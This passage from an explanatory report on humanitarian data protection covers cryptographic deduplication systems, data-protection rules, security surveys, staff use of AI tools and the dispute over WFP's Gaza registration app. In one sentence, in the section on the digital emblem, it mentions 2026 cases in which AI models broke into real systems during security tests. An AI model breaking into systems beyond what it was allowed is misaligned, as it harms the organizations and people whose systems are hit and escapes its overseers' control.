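| Secret sharing | 1,000 people, two irises | 39 seconds | 0.93 GiB |
| Secret sharing | 1,000 people, four fingerprints | 52 seconds | 2.36 GiB |
| Homomorphic encryption | 8,000 people, two irises | 40 seconds | 56 MiB |
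| Homomorphic encryption | 8,000 people, four fingerprints | 4.4 seconds | 155 MiB |
| Trusted hardware | 8,000 people | Under 0.05 seconds | Under 1 KiB |

Network speed may be a bigger obstacle than computation. At 10 megabits per second, sending 56 MiB per applicant takes about 47 seconds, and sending 0.93 GiB takes about 13 minutes. Trusted hardware is by far the fastest option, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, so EdalatNejad and colleagues do not claim that it protects templates long term. They recommend homomorphic encryption for large programmes and secret sharing for small ones.

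Searching a whole database also requires much more accurate biometrics than unlocking a phone does. If a scan wrongly matches a stranger with probability p, the chance that it wrongly matches at least one of N people is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 0.01% and 10,000 people in the database, that chance is 63%, so most genuine newcomers would be turned away. *Janus* addresses this by requiring several scans to match at once. If errors are independent, two irises at 0.01% each give a combined p of one in 100 million, and the chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer falls to about one in 10,000 for the same database.

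However, the system misses more duplicates. If each of four fingerprints fails to match its owner 2% of the time, the system could miss up to 8% of people who come back. Someone can also register again undetected by spoiling just one scan. Missing duplicates seems the better error for an aid organization, since refusing food to a hungry family is worse than feeding one twice.

The researchers deliberately tested *Janus* with random data of the right size instead of real biometrics. This allowed them to measure its speed but not its error rates. Scanners might match farm workers with worn fingertips much less reliably than the people companies usually test them on.

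### Comparing records between organizations

Families can also register with two organizations in the same area, by accident or on purpose. Some estimates put duplicates as high as 15%. Most organizations would rather not collect biometrics to find these duplicates, but sharing their complete lists with each other would expose everyone who registered only once.

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. xDup, a system by Rausch and colleagues, uses a "fuzzy" form that also finds similar entries, since clerks misspell names and many people do not know their exact date of birth. It compares names, dates of birth, gender and parents' names.

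In xDup, a field team's computer cuts each record into two-character fragments, so that "Amina" becomes "am", "mi", "in" and "na". It then converts the fragments into a string of 511 bits, using functions that tend to give the same bit for similar sets of fragments. If two records share a fraction J of their distinct fragments, their strings will differ in about 511 × (1 − J)/2 places. That is about 51 places if they share 80% of the fragments and about 256 if they share none. xDup flags a possible duplicate when the strings differ in 132 places or fewer, which means the records share roughly half their fragments.

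Next, the team splits the string into two random-looking shares and sends them to the headquarters of two different organizations. The two headquarters compare the new record with each stored one as follows:

1. Each headquarters combines its share of the new record with its share of the stored one. The real records differ exactly where these two combined strings differ.
2. For each of the 511 places, the second headquarters picks a random number and prepares two messages. One contains the random number and the other contains the random number plus one. It arranges them so that the first headquarters will receive the higher number if their bits differ.
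3. The first headquarters receives the message that corresponds to its own bit. A method called oblivious transfer stops it from seeing the other message and stops the second headquarters from learning which one it received.
4. The first headquarters adds up its 511 messages, and the second adds up its random numbers. The difference between the totals is the number of places where the records differ, but neither side knows both totals.
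5. A final oblivious transfer checks whether the difference is within the limit, and splits the answer into two shares. Only the field team that asked can put them together.

The threat model assumes that the two headquarters follow the protocol and do not collude. It allows for an armed group controlling local teams, as long as those teams originally entered people's details honestly.

Extrapolating from smaller runs, Rausch and colleagues estimate that the comparison would take 179 minutes at their target size of 2,048 new registrations and 131,072 existing ones. They estimate that an earlier method, MainSEL, would take 84 times as long, or more than ten days. The two headquarters would exchange 456 GiB, so both need excellent connections. The field team would upload only 128 KiB but download 256 MiB of results, which would take about 36 minutes at one megabit per second. Checking a single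 person takes about 11 seconds.

On synthetic data, xDup missed 0.6% of duplicates. In a batch of 2,000 registrations with 300 duplicates (15%), it would find about 298 of them. If it met its target false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also wrongly flag about two of the 1,700 people who had registered only once. A faster method, which looks for exact matches between groups of hashed fragments, would find about 260 duplicates at the same false-positive rate.

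As with re-identification, precision falls when true matches are rare. If only 1% of the batch were duplicates, xDup would find about 20 of them and still wrongly flag two other people, or one in 11 of those flagged.

Members of real families are probably harder to tell apart than the people in the test data. The researchers built that data from the voter register of the US state of North Carolina, adding randomly chosen parents' names and typical clerical errors. Because the parents' names are random, two sisters in the data almost never have the same mother and father on record. Real sisters may have the same surname, gender and parents' names, so they could easily share half of their fragments. If two adult sisters registered their households with different organizations, xDup might well flag them as one person. Testing xDup on invented records with realistic families would be an inexpensive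 next step.

### What the proofs leave out

Suppose a militia takes over a field team's office and makes the staff submit names to xDup. The system will correctly report whether each person has registered with another organization. At eight batches a day, the militia could check half a million names in about a month. Limiting the team to 3,000 queries a week would stretch this to more than three years, but would not protect the 200 people at the top of the militia's list. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge that every deduplication system has this weakness. The office's own files are also at risk, because xDup only removes the need to share them, and the team still keeps its recipients' full details for everyday work.

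Applicants who invent a new name and date of birth can register again without xDup detecting it. A jealous relative or an informer could also try to register under someone else's details to find out whether that person receives aid. Preventing both kinds of deception depends on someone local who can confirm people's identities, such as a village elder, but elders can be bribed or threatened.

After xDup flags a possible duplicate, representatives of the organizations meet and compare the full records. In the example batch, the cryptography would then no longer protect the files of about 300 people. The manual check is still worth having because it is the main protection for the wrongly flagged sisters. The organizations could limit the exposure by letting only the two teams concerned see each pair of records.

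Ordinary software around the protocol can fail too, as the ICRC's login program did in 2021. In *Janus*, the registration station briefly handles every scan in readable form, so malware there could copy each one as people register, without breaching the protected database. Splitting data between two offices also achieves little if the same administrator account works in both. The ICRC's headquarters, delegations and local branches have separate systems, which makes the split more credible, but an organization that buys all its IT from one supplier should first check whether any account has access to both offices' systems.

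### Use in the field

None of the four papers reports using its design with real aid recipients. Aid organizations already use both cards and phones in the field, so there is less uncertainty about the devices themselves.

Most aid systems in use rely on more data than these prototypes do. UNHCR and WFP run central biometric systems, and other organizations compare hashed records. Once a better system is built, someone still has to maintain the software for years, train staff who change every few months and replace lost cards during a flood.

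The token system seems the best candidate for a first trial, because it works offline and an organization can return to paper vouchers if the system fails. xDup needs two organizations to run servers and trust each other not to collude, so negotiating the arrangement could take longer than installing the software.

### How long encryption protects a stolen copy

Once someone has copied a file, better passwords and access rules no longer protect it. Encryption still protects it if the thief doesn't have the key, but the thief can keep the file and wait for the encryption to weaken. EdalatNejad and colleagues aimed to protect biometric templates for at least 20 to 30 years. That is a long time in cryptography, but a child whose irises are scanned at age five will still have the same irises 30 years later.

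Recent events show how uncertain such promises are. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, which is sensible, but it means an aid organization cannot yet tell whether its own encrypted files are affected.

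Two days earlier, NIST, the US standards agency, had concluded that its standards were still sound, but it was responding to different research, a new quantum attack that Anthropic published on 30 November. The attack targets certain problems about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum methods. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, agreed that the attack does not break the main standards, but expects the attack to improve.

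The homomorphic version of *Janus* also relies on a structured-lattice problem, and EdalatNejad and colleagues called it quantum-secure in 2023. NIST's statement does not settle whether that description still holds, because it covers NIST's own standards, which use different schemes and settings. The attack requires a powerful quantum computer, so nobody could use it on a stolen database today. But an organization that wants 30 years of protection should ask cryptographers to reassess the homomorphic version before using it.

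Secret sharing is safer over such a period. One half of a template is random, so nobody can extract anything from it alone, even with future computers or discoveries. An eavesdropper could still recover the template by recording the other half as it travels between the two offices, breaking the connection's encryption years later and also stealing the half in storage. An organization with very sensitive templates might therefore accept the slower version, or carry the halves between offices on a physical drive.

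The phone version of the token system would also be much more vulnerable to quantum computers than the card version, which uses the AES cipher. The phone version calculates its tags with a method that depends on discrete logarithms, a problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Someone with old distribution logs could then link a family's tags from month to month and reconstruct when it collected food. Deleting old tags after the audit would protect families with either version, provided that nobody had already copied them.

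An organization doesn't need to encrypt data it never collects, so before choosing between versions of *Janus*, it should ask whether it needs to scan anyone at all. In a village where the elders know every household, using cards without biometrics may mean handing out a few extra sacks of rice, but it leaves no iris scans for anyone to decrypt in 2050.

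## Security and data-protection practice: guidance, surveys and audits

Most aid organizations still keep recipients' data in ordinary databases and files, so they have to protect it with written rules and basic computer security. The rules are fairly good, but how well organizations follow them is less clear because most of the evidence is self-reported.

### The rules on paper

Two documents cover most of what an organization should do. One is the ICRC's data-protection handbook, which sets out its general rules in *Basic principles of data protection* (Marelli, 2024). The other is *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), which the Data Responsibility Working Group, a body of UN agencies, charities and other aid organizations, wrote for the whole sector. For a food programme, the main duties look like this:

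| Duty | What staff have to do |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before collecting anything, describe the data, consult the people affected, list the risks and choose ways to reduce them |
| Purpose limit | State why the programme needs the data, and do not reuse it for anything incompatible |
| Retention date | Set a period, such as three months or a year. At the end, delete every copy, including backups, or extend the period for a limited time |
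| Access control | Admit only people who need the data, keep a list of them and, if feasible, a history of who has had access |
| Breach response | Write a procedure in advance, log each incident and notify people as the applicable law or policy requires |

The purpose limit still allows some reuse of data. In Marelli's example, an organization that registered people for food and shelter may use the same data to plan medical care. It must aggregate or anonymize the data before using it to plan next year's budget, but a budget rarely needs more than totals.

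Marelli also wants staff to separate what is "nice to know" from what is "necessary to know", and warns against surveys with several hundred questions whose answers may go unused. At the start of an emergency, when nobody yet knows what people will need, he allows staff to collect more than usual and delete the surplus later. Busy teams can easily forget to delete it, so they should set the deletion date when they collect the data.

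Breach notification is the vaguest of the five duties. The Working Group sets no deadline and refers organizations to whatever law, policy or data-sharing agreement applies to them. A charity in the EU has to meet the EU's deadlines, while a UN agency follows its own policy.

Enforcement is weak. The Working Group's principles are explicitly not a compliance standard, and an organization's internal policies override them if the two conflict. Aid workers in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the recommended actions since 2021, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. The most common is an information-sharing protocol, an agreement on which data is sensitive and how organizations may share it. Such protocols are useful, but adopting one doesn't show that anybody deletes old files. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, has gone further and set a minimum standard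 for itself, which the Centre has since revised. The standard also covers activities that OCHA coordinates, such as joint needs assessments, but presumably not the registration databases that WFP and UNHCR run.

The rules leave aid organizations a lot of discretion, as one of the Working Group's examples shows. An armed faction controls the north of a country and demands monthly lists of recipients, along with survey data on each household. Its fighters also stop convoys and demand staff's devices and passwords. The aid organizations carry out an impact assessment, then decide to share personal data to keep working in the area and avoid endangering their staff. They also agree on ways to reduce the risk, such as notifying recipients.

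They may have had no better choice if refusing meant people would starve. But they followed the procedure, and the faction still got the names. Notifying recipients helps only those who can act on the warning, for example by leaving. Before agreeing to hand over names, an organization could offer the number of households in each village instead. The faction could use these counts to check how much food was coming in, but not to find a deserter's parents.

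### Legal protection and its limits

UN agencies and the ICRC have legal immunities, so they can refuse a police demand or court order for their data. Marelli describes such an organization as its own "jurisdiction", because it writes and enforces its own data-protection rules. A local charity has to obey national law, so if a UN agency shares a list of aid recipients with one, the police can demand the list from the charity. Immunity also has a drawback for recipients, because no outside regulator can investigate or fine a UN agency that loses their data.

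Immunity is less reliable when the data is on a commercial supplier's computers. As Raab-Gray explains in *Cloud and Government Access*, many governments can order a cloud company to disclose a customer's data for national security or criminal cases, and the laws generally contain no exemption for humanitarian data. An organization that receives such an order can invoke its immunity or go to court. If the supplier receives the order, the organization depends on the supplier to object, and the law may forbid the supplier to tell the organization about it.

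Raab-Gray's chapter describes the law at the end of 2022. The FBI could then use a National Security Letter to get subscriber and billing records, but not the content of messages. U.S. authorities could use separate foreign-intelligence orders to get the content of some communications by non-Americans abroad. Aid organizations' files can easily become relevant to national-security investigations because neutral organizations talk to armed groups that some governments call terrorists.

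An organization that chooses a cloud supplier is also choosing which governments can demand its data. It can keep its most sensitive files out of public clouds, or encrypt them with a key the supplier never has.

The law of armed conflict also protects humanitarian work from the parties to a war. This protection is clearest for attacks that would disable a hospital or stop a relief operation, and less settled when an intruder only copies files. The ICRC wants to make the protection visible online with a digital emblem, equivalent to the red cross on an ambulance. Burkhalter (2026), in *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, reports that the ICRC has unveiled a prototype meant to protect humanitarian and health organizations from cyberattacks.

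The emblem is not yet ready for use. When the ICRC launched the project's next phase in July 2026, its director-general said that no recognised digital emblem existed, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026). The prototype, which the Swiss university ETH Zurich helped to develop, still needs testing, standardisation and validation. The ICRC also has to decide who may certify that an organization is humanitarian. It needs support from technology companies and diplomats (Foulkes, *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?*, 2026). In November, the World Internet Conference in China selected the project as an "outstanding case" (ICRC, *The Digital Emblem*, 2026), which is a sign of diplomatic interest but not a commitment to respect the emblem.

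Even a finished emblem would stop only attackers who want to obey the law or fear the consequences of breaking it. A spy who copies a marked database may leave no evidence that points to a government, whereas bombing a marked hospital leaves visible damage. The emblem could also help a spy find the right server. *Cybersecurity threats, challenges, and strategies in humanitarian operations* (Anfuso, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2026), a review from Leiden University, cites experts who warn that the emblem will not stop ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) or state-sponsored attacks.

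The emblem may do more to prevent accidents, such as the 2026 cases in which AI models broke into real systems during security tests. If software can read the emblem, developers could train or instruct their models to leave marked systems alone.

### What organizations report about themselves

The Leiden review covers 34 sources, of which only 11 are empirical. Eight are about the ICRC, which is much larger and richer than most aid organizations. The review does not grade the quality of its sources, so weak surveys appear alongside strong ones.

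The figures on actual practice come from small surveys, including those by Mierzwa and Scott, Powazek and Pierson, the CyberPeace Institute and Elshani. Two further sources cover larger organizations. NetHope's *2025 State of Humanitarian and Development Cybersecurity Report* (2025) is a survey of 30 members of a technology consortium for global non-profits. *What Makes Cybersecurity in Humanitarian Aid Different?* (Anfuso, Bartolucci and Del-Real, 2026) draws on interviews with 12 people responsible for cybersecurity or data protection.

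| Survey | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Mierzwa and Scott | 53 non-profits and NGOs | 26 had had ransomware incidents; 49% had no formal cybersecurity unit |
| Powazek and Pierson | 68 non-profits in San Francisco | 71% had experienced phishing; 47% had an IT unit |
| CyberPeace Institute | 25 Dutch NGOs | 28% had fully implemented data-protection policies |
| Elshani | 48 NGOs in Kosovo | 50% had no policy for managing cyber risks |
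| NetHope | 30 global non-profits | 53% had had a breach or other critical data incident |
| Anfuso and colleagues, interviews | 12 staff at headquarters | All had multi-factor login; 7 had a plan for responding to an incident |

These groups differ too much for an average of their results to be meaningful. For example, a food bank in San Francisco does not face the risk of a militia seizing its server. Mierzwa and Scott recruited respondents through mailing lists for technology leaders at non-profits, so organizations without such a leader probably did not answer.

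Response bias is easiest to see in the interview study. The researchers first contacted 105 people, and eight agreed to take part and recommended four more. Someone whose organization has poor security has little reason to spend 45 minutes discussing it with a researcher. All 12 participants worked at headquarters, seven for international charities and four for UN agencies, and none worked for a local charity.

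The interviews still revealed what the questionnaire missed. Ten of the 12 organizations offered regular security training, but for many this was an annual online course. Five had more thorough programmes, such as simulated phishing attacks, and four of those reported that their staff did very poorly on the tests. The Leiden review suggests that organizations with little money should concentrate on people and procedures before technology. That may be right for procedures, but these results are a reason to expect little from training.

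NetHope's figure of 53% was down from 65% the year before, but in a group of 30, that difference is three or four organizations. Even if the 30 were a random sample of a much larger group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. Organizations may also have noticed fewer of their breaches. The survey is better evidence that incidents are common than that they are becoming rarer, and it does not show how many involved recipients' data.

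An audit can test the practices that survey respondents report. In Marelli's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, the last steps of an impact assessment are an expert review or audit and updates when the project changes. After the Gaza breach, Access Now and its co-signatories asked which security assessments WFP had run on its registration app before using it, and whether the results were public. They want donors to require external audits, starting with the organizations the donors fund in Gaza.

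Such an audit is useful only if it examines the system as well as the policy. An auditor could pick 30 people at random whose records should no longer exist and search for them. If the organization had left 10% of expired records undeleted, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^30). The auditor could use the same method to check for open accounts belonging to former staff. A published summary could give the results without describing any flaw that attackers could still use.

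### Why counts of threats do not measure breaches

Cloudflare, a company that filters internet traffic, reported nearly 325 million attacks a day on civil society groups and non-profits in 2025, 241% more than the year before. Each attack in this count is a request that Cloudflare blocked. A single flood of 100,000 requests a second would add 325 million to the count in 54 minutes, and might only slow down a donation page. Anfuso and colleagues cite the figure as evidence of a rising threat, but the total can also rise because more charities sign up for the service.

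The CyberPeace Institute, which helps non-profits with security, has counted more than 600,000 "threats" against civil society since 2018, over 93,000 of them in the humanitarian sector. According to the International Civil Society Centre, the institute detected nearly 380,000 phishing emails and 216,000 exposed credentials, which together would make up almost all of the total. A phishing email in a spam folder counts as much as one that captured an administrator's password, and an exposed credential may be a password that someone stopped using years ago.

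The institute also found 969 vulnerabilities in 38 organizations, an average of about 25 each. This finding is more useful because each organization can fix its own vulnerabilities, but the number depends on how thoroughly the institute looked and doesn't show whether anyone exploited them.

Attacks on login details affected 94% of NetHope's respondents, but only 53% had a breach or other critical data incident of any kind. To find out whether breaches are becoming more common, researchers would need the same organizations to report every confirmed breach each year, along with the number of people whose records the intruder could reach.

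### When staff put case data into AI tools

Staff can also expose data without any attacker. In a survey of 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries, 93% had used AI tools, but only 22% worked for an organization with a formal AI policy (Nhando, 2026, *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*). Seventy percent used the tools daily or weekly, and 69% used commercial products such as ChatGPT, almost always by their own choice.

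People who use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so 93% may be too high. More importantly, these figures do not show how many people entered recipients' data. Summarising a survivor's case notes may cause harm that translating a public vaccination notice does not.

Nhando's clearest example comes from child protection in the Australian state of Victoria, where a caseworker entered names, risk assessments and other case details into ChatGPT to draft a court report. Investigators found that the worker might have used ChatGPT in as many as 100 cases over a year. Nearly 900 employees, 13% of the department's workforce, had accessed it in the second half of 2023. The department was much better funded than most aid organizations, so the same thing could easily happen in a field office with one overworked case manager.

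Once a caseworker has pasted a file into a chatbot, the AI company has a copy. Depending on the terms of service, the company may keep the conversation or use it to train a model. Anyone who steals the caseworker's password may be able to read the conversation too, and a government can order the company to disclose it. The aid organization can't delete a copy in an employee's private account. It may not even know that the copy exists, in which case it could not warn the family described in the file after a breach.

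Data can also reach an AI company through software that an organization already uses. In 2023, the file-storage company Dropbox gave some paying customers a setting, on by default, that let it send file content to OpenAI when they used AI features. Dropbox left the setting off in Canada, Britain and the EU, but affected organizations elsewhere had to find it themselves to turn it off.

Banning AI tools will probably drive staff who depend on them to use them on their personal phones. It is better to give staff an approved tool and a clear rule never to enter anything about an individual aid recipient into any other tool. The text of the current ICRC handbook dates from December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, but its rule against sending personal data through private email accounts applies equally well to private AI accounts. The ICRC has since adopted an AI policy, and *Trying to square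 the circle* (Devidal, 2024) describes how it was developed.

Nhando recommends that organizations first list every AI tool in use, including features inside other software. They should then negotiate contracts under which the supplier:

- may not train models on their data
- must give notice of major product changes and name the other companies involved
- must report breaches by an enforceable deadline
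- leaves new AI features off until the customer approves them.

A large agency can probably get such terms, but a small charity on a free plan cannot. The charity could instead run an open-weight model on its own computer for summaries and translations, if it has someone to maintain it. Staff would still need to use judgement with either option, because the Victorian caseworker's report also contained errors that played down the risk to the child.

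### Evidence for the basic measures

The surveys record which measures organizations have but do not show whether those measures prevent breaches. The best evidence on prevention comes from a handful of individual cases and from what is known about how attacks work.

The ICRC breach and the NCSC's assessment of recent AI-assisted attacks both strongly support fast patching, although it cannot help against a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Surveys barely cover patching. In the interview study, 11 of the 12 organizations kept security software such as antivirus updated, but this doesn't show whether they patched other software, such as the login program that the ICRC had failed to patch. A better survey question would be how many days an organization took to fix its last critical flaw.

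All 12 organizations had multi-factor login, usually two-factor authentication. This protection is valuable because nearly all of NetHope's respondents had faced attacks on login details. But an organization can truthfully answer "yes" when only its headquarters email is protected this way. An intruder may then get in through an old field database, a partner's account or a flaw in the login software.

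Endpoint monitoring helped the ICRC find intruders that its older defences had missed. This is only one case, but it is persuasive because the ICRC had both kinds of defence at the same time. Monitoring needs someone to respond to the alerts, and all 12 people in the interview study worried about a shortage of security or IT staff. A small charity will usually have to pay an outside company to respond to them.

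The evidence for separating systems also comes mainly from the ICRC, where the attackers did not reach the other servers. Marelli recommends that health data be kept apart from other personal data and seen only by health workers and specially authorised staff. Separation is somewhat less convenient, since staff may have to log in twice or copy information by hand.

Deletion doesn't need an experiment to show that it works, since nobody can steal, seize or subpoena a record that no longer exists anywhere. A programme that registers 50,000 new people a year and deletes their records after two years never holds more than about 100,000. Without deletion, it would hold 500,000 after ten years. The Leiden review found that policies for destroying sensitive data are common. Someone still has to check the backups and the partners' copies to confirm that the data is gone.

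Deletion is also the measure that can harm recipients most. Marelli points out that an aid organization's files may be the only record of who someone is or what happened to them, and may support a claim for reparations decades later. Tracing a missing relative can also take decades. An organization should therefore keep such files in a separate, closely guarded archive, and delete ration lists and old addresses as soon as it can.

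A channel for outside warnings is cheap, but the evidence for it is less certain and consists mainly of the alleged warning about WFP's Gaza app and the notice that alerted UNDP to a data theft. A public email address works only if someone reads it every day, can test the claims and has the authority to switch a system off. Access Now and its co-signatories also want humanitarian staff to join the emergency response teams through which governments and companies exchange warnings.

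There is even less research on notifying people after a breach. None of the 34 sources in the Leiden review describes how aid organizations communicate during a cyber incident, and only seven of the 12 organizations in the interview study had a response plan. The ICRC needed months to contact people individually, and WFP was slow to send even its first message. Organizations can do much of the work in advance, such as translating messages and agreeing with radio stations and community leaders on how to spread them. A yearly rehearsal would show whether an organization can still reach people whose phone numbers have changed.

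### Whether to collect the data at all

Access Now and its co-signatories argue that better security would not settle whether WFP should have built its Gaza app. They asked WFP to keep the app offline until a risk assessment specific to Gaza had shown that the harms could be prevented or reduced. More broadly, they want aid organizations to stop collecting personal data in humanitarian settings until they have justified the need for it, consulted the people affected, commissioned independent security audits and set strict limits on how long they keep the data.

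WFP argues mainly that the app helps to feed the right people. In annual reports that Access Now quotes, WFP says the app was key to identifying at-risk groups more effectively, including households headed by women, and prioritizing those facing the worst hardship. WFP also reports that remote registration saves $11.50 per household, which would come to $6.9 million if it applied to all 600,000 households in the breach.

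These benefits are substantial, especially when donor funding is shrinking, as the International Civil Society Centre notes. An agency that cannot feed everyone needs a way to choose whom to feed, and money it spends on registration desks cannot buy food. But the claim about targeting comes from WFP itself. WFP could test it by visiting a random sample of households and comparing how many of the neediest the app missed with how many a community list missed. Families without a working phone may be among those the app misses.

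Fraud control is another good reason to collect some data. If 5% of 600,000 registrations were duplicates, 30,000 rations would go to households that had already received one. An ID number is enough to catch most of these duplicates, without recording when a family last moved or whether someone is pregnant. Those details may help decide who gets aid first, but WFP could use them to assign a priority level and then delete them.

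Donors' demands are a weaker reason to keep detailed files. A donor is right to ask for proof that food reached real people, but totals and an auditor's spot checks can provide it, and the card systems that researchers have designed could do so without a central list. Access Now and its co-signatories want organizations to justify data collection by recipients' interests, not donors' requirements. Donors also make security harder to pay for when they restrict grants to particular activities. In a survey of non-profits around Washington, DC, cited in the Leiden review, Ermicioi found that many could not freely spend their money on cybersecurity for this reason.

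The hardest question in the dispute is what would replace the app. Access Now and its co-signatories insist that their conditions must not delay aid, but registering in person means journeys and queues, and their own statement describes attacks on people seeking aid in Gaza. A long halt could therefore also have led to deaths. Pausing the app until WFP had found and fixed the flaw was clearly justified. After that, it was probably better to restart it with fewer questions and automatic deletion, and to offer another way to register for families who did not want their details in a database.

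WFP has since restarted the app. Whether that was reasonable depends largely on which questions it removed beforehand, how long it now keeps the answers and whether an independent tester has tried to break in. WFP could publish this information without helping an attacker.
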